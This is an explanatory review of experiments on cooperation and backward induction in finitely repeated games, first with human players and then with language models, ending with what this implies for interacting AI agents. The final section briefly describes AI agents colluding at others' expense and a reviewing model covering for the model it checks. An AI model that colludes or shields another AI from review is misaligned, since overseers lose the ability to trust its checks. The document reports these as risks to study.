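Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, tested how much people cooperate when they cannot build a reputation. They had 40 people play 20 single-round games, each against a new opponent, and arranged the matches so that no choice could influence a later opponent, even indirectly. Another 30 people played some single-round games for practice and then two games of ten rounds. In each round, players earned 800 points each if both cooperated and 350 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 1,000 and the cooperator earned 0. Each point gave a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning a dollar.

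In the last ten single-round games, people cooperated 22% of the time. Five of the 40 people (12.5%) cooperated in more than half of these games, and Cooper and colleagues classified them as altruists. Only one of the five cooperated every time, which suggests that most altruists want to cooperate only with someone who is likely to do the same. Reputation cannot explain cooperation in these games, so whatever part of it was not error is evidence of a real preference for cooperating.

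In the ten-round games, people cooperated 52% of the time in the first game and 57% in the second. Altruists alone cannot explain this much cooperation. If altruists cooperated in round 1 and selfish players never did, only pairs of altruists would still be cooperating in round 2. For cooperation to stay above 50%, as it did through round 9, more than 70% of the players would have to be altruists. But with that many altruists, selfish players would want to cooperate too, which contradicts the assumption that they never do.

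The reputation model did not fit well either. A selfish player cooperates in round 9 only if the other player's reputation has reached about 31%. A small initial reputation can grow that much only if many selfish players have revealed themselves by defecting in earlier rounds. The model therefore predicts that cooperation starts near 70% and falls below 10% by round 5. In the experiment, cooperation stayed high until round 9 and was still above 20% in round 10, when every selfish player should defect.

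Cooper and colleagues also checked individual choices. They counted a pair as consistent with the theory if neither player cooperated after either had defected, and neither cooperated in the last round. Only three of the 30 pairs met this standard, as did 15 of the 60 individual records. A mixture of altruism and reputation building fit about 30% of pairs. This is strong evidence against the exact equilibrium, but the test is severe because a single slip in ten rounds makes a pair fail.

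### Altruists in the centipede

A small share of altruists can have a larger effect in the centipede game. *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) used a version in which a pile of money grew until a player stopped the game by taking the larger part. Even after ten games, fewer than 10% of players took the money at their first chance, and in a longer version fewer than 2% did, according to Embrey and colleagues. Most people stopped earlier with practice, but some never stopped.

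McKelvey and Palfrey explained this with a reputation model in which some players are altruists who always pass, and selfish players imitate them for a while. Caltech's magazine, Engineering & Science (1994), pointed out that the imitation works even on a selfish opponent, who may take you for an altruist and pass once more to exploit you later. According to Cooper and colleagues, McKelvey and Palfrey estimated the share of altruists at about 5%, far more than the 1 in 243 needed in Rosenthal's ten-node game.

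In a growing pile, though, passing is also generous, and it raises the two players' total payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey, with Mark Fey, removed this feature in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (1996) by keeping the total the same at every node. Stopping at the equilibrium point now also gave the fair outcome, but players still often failed to stop there. Neither kindness nor fairness can explain that failure, so some of the passing in the original game was probably error too. This result favours explanations based on slow learning, or on near-optimization of the kind Rosenthal described, in which people make mistakes that lose them little.

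Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, looked for a new prediction to test the preference account, because it is easy to invent preferences that fit known results. In their model, each person prefers to cooperate if the chance that the other player cooperates is above a personal threshold. Some people's thresholds are so low that they always cooperate, and others' are so high that they never do. Players can't see each other's thresholds, so cooperating now leads the other player to expect cooperation later.

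They applied the model to a prisoner's dilemma played twice, in which the experimenter can divide a fixed total stake between the two rounds. Moving money to the second round gives players more reason to cooperate in the first, because they have more to gain from being trusted. But it also leaves less money in the first round, when people cooperate most. The model predicts that players earn most when the second round is worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. The experiment confirmed that players earn most when the first round has the smaller stake. This result favours an explanation that combines real differences in preference with reputation, and it is more persuasive than a fit to old data.

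### Chess players

If people pass in the centipede game because they cannot follow the induction, good strategic thinkers should stop sooner. McKelvey and Palfrey's data contained a hint of this. According to Engineering & Science, the Caltech students took the money so quickly that there were hardly any observations of them in the late rounds.

Two later studies tested chess players, who are practised at reasoning backward. In *Field Centipedes* (2009), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that 69% of chess players stopped at the first node when playing one another, and that every grandmaster did. In a separate laboratory experiment, students playing against chess players came much closer to the backward-induction result than students usually do. In *Checkmate* (2011), however, Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that chess players, some of them world-class, hardly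 ever stopped at the first node.

Levitt and colleagues also gave their players a game that requires only backward induction. Two players take turns adding a small number to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. If the number can be anything from 1 to 9, a player who reaches 90 can always win, because the opponent must then leave a total between 91 and 99, from which the player can reach 100. The same is true of 80, 70 and so on back to 10. Many of the chess players worked this out, but those who did were no more likely than the others to stop in the centipede game.

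The race to 100 has a winning plan that works against any opponent. The centipede has no such plan, since moving on in Rosenthal's version is worthwhile only if the opponent is more than one-third likely to move on too. A grandmaster who understands the induction perfectly should still move on against someone likely to do the same. The students in the 2009 experiment seem to have stopped because they expected a chess player to stop, since just facing one could not have made them better at induction.

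Embrey and colleagues therefore list both studies among those about beliefs rather than ability. The results favour doubt about the other player as an explanation over a simple failure to reason. The results do not explain why one group of chess players expected their opponents to stop and the other apparently did not.

### Why practice seemed to work in both directions

If people learn slowly, they should start to defect earlier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as they gain experience. Selten and Rolf Stoecker found this in 1986. Their participants played 25 games of ten rounds, with a new opponent in each game. The share of games in which both players cooperated until someone defected, and both defected afterwards, rose from 17.8% in the first five games to 95.6% in the last five. The average round in which players intended to defect first fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25.

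Defection moved earlier by about 0.15 rounds per game, and at a steady pace it would have taken more than 40 further games to reach round 1. These figures are rough because Selten and Stoecker inferred some intentions from players' written comments and could not do so for every player in every game. They left open whether cooperation would eventually disappear or settle at some level.

Andreoni and Miller found the opposite. Among their Partners, the average round of the first defection rose from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the twentieth. Taken at face value, this means that people moved further from backward induction as they gained experience.

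Embrey and colleagues resolved the conflict by reanalysing the raw data from five earlier experiments, with 340 participants, and running a new one. Their explanation centres on what they call a threshold strategy, in which a player cooperates as long as the other does, up to a chosen round, and defects from then on. Beginners often defect early, return to cooperation, and defect again. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the share of play that fitted any threshold strategy rose from 29% in the first game to 79% in the last, and the share rose in every other experiment as well.

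A player might always plan to defect from round 5 but at first follow that plan only 60% of the time, sometimes defecting in round 1 or 2 by mistake. As the mistakes disappear, the average first defection moves later, although the plan has not changed. Meanwhile, players who have mastered such threshold strategies learn to defect one round before their opponents, so they plan to defect earlier and earlier. Whether the average first defection moves later or earlier depends on which kind of learning is faster.

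The new experiment showed both. In an eight-round game with payoffs that favoured cooperation, people first defected in round 5.3 on average, in both the first 15 games and the last 15, even though cooperation was unravelling. Among pairs who had cooperated in round 1, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier with every ten games. The last round in which people cooperated also moved steadily earlier.

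This weakens one part of Cooper and colleagues' case against reputation. Their participants played only two ten-round games, and many pairs failed part of the test because they resumed cooperating after stopping, which is typical of beginners. Practised players would have passed that part more often, whatever their reasons for cooperating.

Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth (2006) provide more direct evidence of slow learning. Their participants played 20 games of ten rounds and learned to cooperate more in early rounds and less in late ones. When each choice paid a random amount with the same average as before, both changes were smaller. Randomness makes it harder to see which choices pay more, so it should slow people who learn from results but not affect risk-neutral players who have worked out an equilibrium in advance.

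### Payoffs matter more than the number of steps

People cooperate more in longer games. Many researchers have attributed this to the difficulty of reasoning backward through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested another explanation, that a longer game increases the reward for cooperating but not the risk, because a cautious cooperator still risks only one bad round.

They measure this with the lowest probability of facing a grim player at which it is as good to play grim as to defect throughout, when those are the only two strategies. Over N rounds it is

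(P − S) / [(N − 1)(R − P) + (P − S) − (T − R)].

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is 1/(2N − 3) for N rounds, or 1/17 for ten rounds. It was 1/19 in the earlier bet on tit-for-tat, where the cooperative player also planned to defect in the last round.

Their experiment used New York University undergraduates, who played 20 or 30 games against changing opponents. Mutual cooperation paid 51 and mutual defection 39. In an easy version, defecting against a cooperator paid 63 and left the cooperator with 22. In a difficult version, those payoffs were 87 and 5. Games lasted four or eight rounds.

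| Game | Required belief that the other plays grim | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, games 16–30 | Cooperation in the last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game were designed to require the same belief. The eight-round game takes twice as many steps of backward induction, yet cooperation rates in round 1 did not differ significantly. If the number of steps kept people from unravelling the game, the eight-round version should have produced more cooperation. The pooled data from older experiments fit this result. Game length predicts cooperation in round 1, but most of its effect disappears after controlling for the required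 belief.

Embrey and colleagues think this supports Radner's idea that players nearly optimize, weighing the gain from defecting first against the loss from defecting too soon. In the easy eight-round game, many people used plans that were not the best reply to the other participants, but these plans earned them only a little less. Near-optimization explains less in the difficult eight-round game. Embrey and colleagues estimate that constant defection was the best plan there in both the first game and the last, but more than half of the participants cooperated in round 1 of the later games.

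The result also fits any theory in which people are unsure what the other player will do, including the reputation model. It fits less well with a version of that model in which beliefs stay the same from one game to the next, because the participants' beliefs clearly changed with experience.

### Whether the unravelling ever finishes

Even after 30 games, only the difficult four-round game showed a clear decline in round-1 cooperation. To see what more practice might do, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant separately and simulated up to 1,000 games. In the model, a person starts with beliefs about opponents' strategies, revises them after each game, and usually picks a strategy that would do well if those beliefs were right. The model also allows for slips, which can become rarer with practice.

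In the easy eight-round game, simulated cooperation in round 1 could stay above 80% long after an experiment would have ended. By the thousandth game, cooperation had dropped to about 20% in round 4, 9% in round 5 and 1% in round 8, and overall it was still falling slightly. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10%.

The payoffs, rather than the people, caused the difference. When the simulated participants from the easy eight-round game faced the difficult payoffs instead, their cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. Removing the most cooperative people from the simulation made cooperation unravel only a little faster. These results suggest that cooperation lasts mainly because people learn slowly, at a speed that depends on how much they lose by cooperating too long, and that committed cooperators contribute only a little.

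Andrew Mao and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer experiment and found a much larger role for them. They recruited 94 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play up to 400 ten-round games with random opponents over 20 consecutive weekdays. The first defection in a game came earlier as the days passed, as in the shorter studies, but cooperation had mostly stabilized by the end of the first week. Embrey and colleagues attribute this stability to the roughly 40% of participants who never defected first, even when this significantly reduced their earnings.

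A real preference for not betraying a cooperative partner best explains why these people kept to the same costly plan through hundreds of games. Slow learning does not explain such persistence well, and neither does near-optimization, because the losses were not small. Reputation cannot explain why they cooperated in the last round, when they no longer had a reputation to protect. If these people had such a preference, the other 60% could have been acting selfishly when they cooperated for most of each game.

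Steady cooperators can stop the unravelling, as an example with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows. Suppose that 40% of players never defect first, and that everyone else currently starts to defect in round 8 of ten. A selfish player who starts in round 7 earns 26 points against either kind of opponent. One who waits until round 10 earns 32 against a steady cooperator and 23 against the others, an average of 26.6. Selfish players therefore have no reason to start defecting in round 7.

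The share of steady cooperators has to be fairly large for this to work. Compared with waiting until round 10, defecting one round before the other selfish players gains 3 points against each of them but loses 2 points per round against a steady cooperator. If fewer than one player in seven is a steady cooperator, selfish players do better by defecting before one another, all the way back to round 1. The 12.5% of altruists in Cooper and colleagues' single-round games would fall just below that threshold, while Mao and colleagues' 40% is far above it. Different payoffs and participants may explain some of the gap. But single-round games with strangers may also miss people who would defect against someone they have just met but not against a partner who has cooperated with them for nine rounds. Selten suspected such reluctance when he wrote of the secondary utilities that develop during play.

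## How language models play games with a known end

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers have had such models play the same finite games as people, under more controlled conditions. They can start each game without any record of earlier ones, replace the model's opponent with a simple program, and repeat the game hundreds of times for a few cents a game. But the model's only information about the game is in the prompt, the text it receives before each move, and a single omission there can make backward induction irrelevant.

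### When the model does not know which round is last

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected a mistake in the first version of their paper. Seven models released between July 2024 and November 2025 exchanged messages and played a 15-round repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first version compared their play with constant defection, the backward-induction result for a game known to last 15 rounds. But the prompts gave only the current round number, not the total.

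A model in round 15 therefore had no reason to treat it as the last. If the model thought there was at least a 50% chance of another round after each one, and expected its opponent to play the grim strategy, cooperating was a good choice, just as in a game with no fixed end. The models cooperated in 94.5% of moves in the first two rounds and in 89.5% over the last five. Patient, rational players could do the same in an open-ended game, so the large gap between these rates and a prediction of zero need not be a departure from rational play, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the comparison.

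Those percentages also exclude a recording error that looked like unravelling. The models could use at most 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per answer, and Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, often used them all up on reasoning before it reached a decision. The software recorded these empty answers as defections, in 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves. Cooperation falls to 76% in the uncorrected records, mostly because of this error.

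An experiment on open-ended play can avoid the first problem by stating the chance that the game will continue. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) told models from 2023 to 2025 that each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. With the usual payoffs, the grim strategy can sustain cooperation at 10% and 25% but not at 75%. The models often mentioned the stated chance when they explained their moves. This design tests whether the prospect of future rounds affects the models' moves, but it can't test backward induction because there is no known last round to reason back from.

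### Three patterns over ten rounds

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026), Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play. The study covers 25 models and 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another and fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, five times in each combination. Nine of the most capable models played only the fixed programs, once in each combination.

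The table gives the share of games in which a model cooperated in a given round. It pools ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Released | Round 1 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% | 62.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 100% | 65.5% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0% |
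| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 62.5% | 32.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 89.7% | 50.0% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | August 2025 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso distinguishes models that cooperate to the end (Claude Opus 4.6), models that defect only in round 10 (Gemini 3 Pro) and models that defect throughout (GPT-5 Nano). Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls between the first two groups.

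Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, far above the 3–4% that Embrey and colleagues found among practised students. Much of its decline from 100% may come from its opponents' defections rather than the approaching end. Over the whole game, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. If it kept to those rates in round 10, about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. Some of the fixed programs always defect, so the model may have cooperated with nearly every cooperative opponent to the end.

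Affonso suggests that cooperation is a "terminal value" for these models, which training has led them to pursue for its own sake. Their written reasoning does refer to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But the sample prompt only describes the points and asks for a choice. It doesn't tell the model to earn as many points as it can, which is the goal that backward induction assumes. Cooperating with a cooperator in round 10 also gives up only 2 points out of a possible 32, the kind of loss that Radner's near-optimizers would accept. And zero cooperation is the wrong benchmark for one game in the pool, in which players decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded, because it has equilibria in which some go and others stay at home.

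Constant defection is just as hard to interpret. GPT-5 Nano's play matches the backward-induction result, but a player who treats every round as a separate game would also always defect. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of this simpler reasoning from Qwen3-8B, a model from April 2025. In a 30-round game, the model assigns the opponent a probability p of cooperating, calculates that cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, and defects because the second is always larger. The calculation leaves out all later rounds, including the last one.

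Jung, Oh and colleagues changed Qwen3-8B's play by adding a sentence to the prompt pointing out that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. The gap between the model's cooperation with generous opponents and with exploitative ones then grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. A player who defected because of backward induction would have learned nothing from that sentence. Nobody has reported the same test for GPT-5 Nano, but it cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, which is a poor strategy against tit-for-tat over ten rounds.

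### Whether Gemini was building a reputation

Affonso explains Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop in round 10 by arguing that the model was playing the reputation equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues, in which an ordinary player imitates a reciprocating one until near the end. This fits the vocabulary of the model's reasoning, which often includes "trust" and "reputation" through round 9, then shifts to "strategic" and "defect".

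But a player can behave this way without any concern for reputation. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth is the best reply to tit-for-tat or the grim strategy, so a player who is sure of facing such an opponent would choose it, whatever the opponent thought. A player building a reputation must expect the opponent to be unsure what kind of player it is facing, and must cooperate to preserve that doubt. Gemini 3 Pro's opponents were fixed programs with no beliefs to influence. It may not have known this, so it could still have been trying to build a reputation, but we can't tell from its moves.

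The timing of defection also casts doubt on the reputation model as an explanation. Defecting in round 10 takes only one step of backward induction, which is noticing that nobody can retaliate afterwards. Unravelling takes a second step, in which a player expects the opponent to notice this too and so defects in round 9 as well. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of games in both round 8 and round 9, so there is no sign that it took the second step. In the turn-taking version of the reputation model, an ordinary second mover with a small dose already defects some of the time just before the last round. Simultaneous moves may change the details, but a sudden drop in cooperation in round 10 looks more like a best reply to a reciprocator.

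There are too few data to settle the matter. The percentages for Gemini 3 Pro come from 61 games, spread over many combinations of game and opponent, with a single trial of each. The absence of cooperation in all 61 last rounds is clear enough, but a small change between rounds 8 and 9 could easily be missed. The experiment also could not show unravelling through experience, because the prompts contained only the history of the current game, whereas the students in Embrey and colleagues' experiment began defecting earlier over the course of many games.

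Das, Dube and a colleague (2026) sought more direct evidence of a model's beliefs in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model from January 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They cut that reasoning off after each sentence, asked the model what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do, and recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer. In 250 games against five kinds of fixed program, its belief about the opponent usually shifted before its choice of move did.

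The model also often abandoned a correct identification of its opponent. Almost half of its rounds against tit-for-tat ended with the wrong identification, and in 94.6% of those it had identified tit-for-tat correctly earlier in the round. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as a program that always defects, and then kept defecting itself.

These games had no announced end, so they provide no evidence about how models play last rounds. But the method would work well in round 9 of a ten-round game. Researchers could ask a model like Gemini 3 Pro whether it expects the opponent to reciprocate, and separately what it thinks the opponent expects of it, which is the belief the reputation theory depends on.

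### A response to the kind of game

Some models play differently in finite and open-ended games but don't change their play in the last round. In the June 2026 working paper *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo tested the Qwen 2.5 models, released in September 2024, in a ten-round public goods game. In each round, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player who contributes one loses 0.6 while the group receives 1.6 in total. Backward induction predicts that nobody contributes.

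People in the comparison data started by contributing about half their tokens and gave 0.91 fewer each round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average over the rounds at every model size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers).

In a second test, models were told either that the game had ten rounds or that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended version. This is consistent with theory, since full contribution can be an equilibrium in the open-ended game but not in the ten-round one. If all four players contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens per round. A player who keeps everything gets 44 in that round, but only 20 in each later one if the others then stop contributing. Gaining 12 tokens now is not worth losing 12 in every later round if the game is at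 least 50% likely to continue each time.

However, an 80% chance of continuing gives an average of only five rounds, so the largest model contributed more in the game with the shorter expected length. When the prompt announced, "This is the final round," the model still gave its usual amount at all but one of the temperature settings, which control how random its answers are. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a response associated with a kind of game instead of calculating from its position in the game. The results fit that conclusion, but the final-round test has a flaw. In the sample prompt, the announcement follows the results of just two rounds of a game that is supposed to last ten, which could confuse even a careful reader.

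Neither model seems to reason back through the whole game. The largest Qwen 2.5 model distinguishes a finite game from an open-ended one but does not defect at the end. Gemini 3 Pro defects at the end, but its play shows no sign of unravelling.

A third possibility is that cooperation fades gradually. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro play a Cournot-style game of output competition and a game of bidding for shares of a resource. They fitted a formula in which the weight an agent gives to the others' profits is proportional to the share of rounds remaining, so it halves by the middle of a ten-round game. Cooperation therefore declines earlier than the theory requires, since near-optimizing firms in the two-firm market could keep the full cartel going until three periods before the end. A gradual decline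 is easier in these games than in the prisoner's dilemma, because players can cooperate a little less each round. But Yao and colleagues derived the formula partly from the agents' own explanations, and one of their prompts told agents to bid low, match low bids and punish high ones. Cooperation under that prompt is weak evidence of what agents would do without those instructions.

### Centipede players with assigned preferences

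The centipede game separates the steps of backward induction more clearly, because each step has its own node. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (October 2026), Saponara, Abels and colleagues used a six-node version. The pot grows at each node, and the player who stops takes three-quarters of it. If nobody stops, both players get nothing in one variant and half the pot each in the other.

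As this game proceeds, a player needs to be more and more confident that the other will move on to justify moving on themselves, whereas in Rosenthal's game the required probability stays at one-third. The last column applies to a player who would stop at their next turn.

| Node | Who decides | Payoffs if that player stops (A, B) | Chance that the other moves on, above which moving on pays |
|---|---|---|---|
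| 1 | A | 30, 10 | 14% |
| 2 | B | 20, 60 | 33% |
| 3 | A | 90, 30 | 45% |
| 4 | B | 40, 120 | 54% |
| 5 | A | 150, 50 | Never pays |
| 6 | B | 60, 180 | Never pays |

Saponara and colleagues tested eight models with reasoning switched off and measured the probability that each would answer "stop" at each node. Three models from 2026 (GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B) almost always stopped. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, was certain to stop from node 3 on, which would make sense for a player with less than 45% confidence in the other player. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, never stopped in the version with an equal split at the end. Trust in the other player can't explain this, because continuing at nodes 5 and 6 lowers a player's own payoff whatever the other does.

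The researchers then gave the models preferences taken from real people. Participants in an earlier experiment had made six choices about dividing points with a stranger, and these choices measure how much a person values someone else's payoff. Each prompt listed one participant's choices and told the model to act accordingly. Models given more generous profiles were generally less likely to stop, but they stopped slightly more often at node 6 of the version that ends with nothing for anyone, where stopping is better for both players.

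Assigning the models preferences also brought their choices closer to the human data, reducing the average error by 36% in the version with an equal split and by 25% in the other. In that other version, a player who tossed a coin at every node was still closer to the human data than all but two of the models. Three of the eight models did very badly on the comprehension test from the human experiment, so their choices may not reflect an understanding of the payoffs.

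This experiment tests whether preferences change play, not whether doubt about the other player does. The prompts did not mention the other player's preferences. With reasoning switched off, the models also could not write out the induction, so their choices are closer to first impressions. The study is more useful for showing that a prompt can create players with roughly the dispositions an experimenter chooses, which an experiment on doses would need.

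### Two cooperators among five players

Jung, Oh and colleagues came closest to such an experiment in May 2026. They formed groups of five agents, all running the same model. In each episode, every pair played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt stated the number of rounds and told agents to maximize their total score. Agents also saw anonymous records of earlier episodes but could not recognize a previous partner. In some groups, two of the five had extra instructions to keep cooperating, to forgive occasional defections and not to exploit the final rounds. The idea comes from Mao and colleagues' experiment with people, in which some players cooperated steadily.

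The table shows how the presence of the two cooperators changed the play of the other three agents. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem before answering, while the instruction-tuned models here are trained mainly to follow requests.

| Model | Released | Kind | Change in cooperation (percentage points) | Change in the round of first defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | Reasoning | +14.2 | 1.3 later |
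| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | January 2025 | Reasoning | +11.8 | 0.5 later |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | November 2025 | Reasoning | +0.9 | No real change |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | Instruction-tuned | −11.5 | No real change |
| Gemma-3-12B | March 2025 | Instruction-tuned | −8.9 | 2.9 earlier |

On average, cooperation rose by 9 points among the reasoning models and fell by 10 among the others, though Olmo's cooperation rate hardly changed. There were only two or three small models of each kind, so the difference may have more to do with the particular models than with how they were trained.

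The experiment also has too many cooperators to test whether a small suspicion has a large effect. Two of the five agents are cooperators, so each of the other three has a 50% chance of facing one. That is the same chance as in Andreoni and Miller's group with the most computer opponents, and far above the 1 in 17 at which the grim strategy matches constant defection. Reciprocating can therefore be worthwhile even if no ordinary player imitates a cooperator.

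The cooperators were also not behavioural types in the strict sense, because they did not follow a fixed plan. Gemma's cooperators cooperated 23.5 points less in mixed groups than in groups made up entirely of cooperators. The cooperators' instructions also weakened the threat of punishment that makes tit-for-tat effective. If a cooperator punishes a defection for one round and then cooperates again, an opponent who always defects earns 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, which is the same as steady cooperation earns. If the cooperator overlooks some defections, as its instructions allowed, constant defection earns more. The lower cooperation among the instruction-tuned models could therefore be exploitation, but it could also be confusion, since in a separate test Llama cooperated more after cooperating with an opponent who defected than after mutual cooperation.

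The agents saw records of earlier episodes, so this experiment could have shown unravelling through experience. But many agents defected early and then went back to cooperating, as human beginners do, and Jung, Oh and colleagues found that the round of first defection was a less clear sign of unravelling than it is in people.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives models a small, known chance of meeting a reciprocator and then varies both that chance and the length of the game. The design would be simple. A model plays against either a tit-for-tat program or another copy of itself, and the prompt tells every player the exact probability of each. Any ordinary player could then pass for the program. The turn-taking prisoner's dilemma is the best choice, because its equilibrium is known. If only the second mover might be the program, players with the usual payoffs should be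 certain to cooperate for this many rounds:

| Chance of a tit-for-tat program | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| 1% | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 10% | 2 | 7 | 17 |

If models build reputations, the uncertain stretch at the end should grow by about two rounds each time the chance falls tenfold, but should not grow as the game gets longer. A model that has only learned to defect when no rounds remain would defect only in the last round, in every cell of the table. A model that cooperates for the sake of cooperating would keep doing so even in the top row. Play in that row would also show whether a model starts with suspicions of its own, like the homemade priors that Camerer and Weigelt found in people.

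Affonso paid about 15 cents per trial for Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive model in the study. At that price, a hundred games in each of the 12 cells would cost only a few hundred dollars, even with a model on both sides.

The experiment would need repeating for each new model, because play changes so much between versions. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini (July 2024) to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash (early 2025) to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025). Within about four months, OpenAI's main model went from hardly ever stopping in the centipede game to stopping at node 3. The newest models in all these experiments came out in the first half of 2026, so the results may already be a poor guide to how models from late 2026 play.

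## What exact-rationality models can support about interacting AI agents

Companies have begun to let AI agents trade, negotiate and manage shared systems for them, often before anyone has tested the particular agents that will interact. Backward induction can forecast behavior without data. It predicts that two selfish agents will both defect in every round of a prisoner's dilemma if they know how many rounds they will play.

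Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, explain why getting this wrong in either direction would be harmful. Often we want agents to cooperate. In one benchmark they describe, language models had to share fisheries and pastures and limit pollution, and even the best models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of runs. In other settings cooperation is collusion, where agents work together at someone else's expense. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Several AI safety methods also depend on models not cooperating, such as having one model check another's work. A safety engineer might find backward induction reassuring there, since it predicts that a reviewer and a reviewed model that meet a fixed number of times will never start covering for each other.

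### The case for the exact model

*Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) describes AI research as an attempt to build a machine version of *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. People depart from the theory because they miscount, tire or care about fairness. Developers can try to train such departures out of a model, and users can tell it exactly what to maximize. According to *AI Plays?* (2025), AI behaviour should approach rationality in the limit, and traditional game theory may suit such agents better than it suits groups of people.

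Some evidence supports this. The 25 models that Affonso tested differed greatly in how much they cooperated, but they played competitive games similarly and roughly as the theory predicts. They played close to the equilibrium in matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. They also bid roughly what an item was worth to them in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

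In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to benefit another agent they would never meet again. If nobody else learns of the decision, the helper gains nothing by helping, and the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is never to help. Reasoning models tended to withhold help when they could gain nothing from it and to help when a good reputation made it worthwhile. Chat models often helped even when they could gain nothing, but not all of them did. With no information about past behaviour, GPT-4o Mini helped 36% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped.

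These results are good evidence that capable models follow incentives, but backward induction also requires common knowledge that the agents are selfish optimizers. Bidding your true value in a second-price auction is best whatever the others bid. Hammond and colleagues note that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium play guarantees a minimum payoff even against an opponent who departs from it. Neither case requires confidence in the opponent's rationality. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, an agent that follows its incentives perfectly will still cooperate if it thinks the other agent may reciprocate. Making each agent more capable removes its mistakes but doesn't create the common knowledge that backward induction requires.

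Agents that could inspect each other's code might come closer to common knowledge. Hammond and colleagues discuss such transparency as a source of trust, but say most results about it are still theoretical. Transparency would not clearly favour defection, because an agent that others can inspect can also commit to cooperating with agents that have made the same commitment.

### The case against it in long interactions

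In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian called it "a troubling fact" that reasoners with unlimited computing power can only defect in a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length. They listed this result among the reasons to study agents with limited computing power.

A stronger objection is that anyone who forecasts defection from the start of a long turn-taking prisoner's dilemma is relying on a belief that no feasible test could justify, namely that tit-for-tat types are extremely rare. In a ten-round game, a chance of just over 1 in 59,049 of facing such a type is enough to start cooperation. To be 95% confident that these types are rarer than this, a tester would have to meet about 177,000 independently chosen counterparts without finding one. For 20 rounds, the number is more than ten billion.

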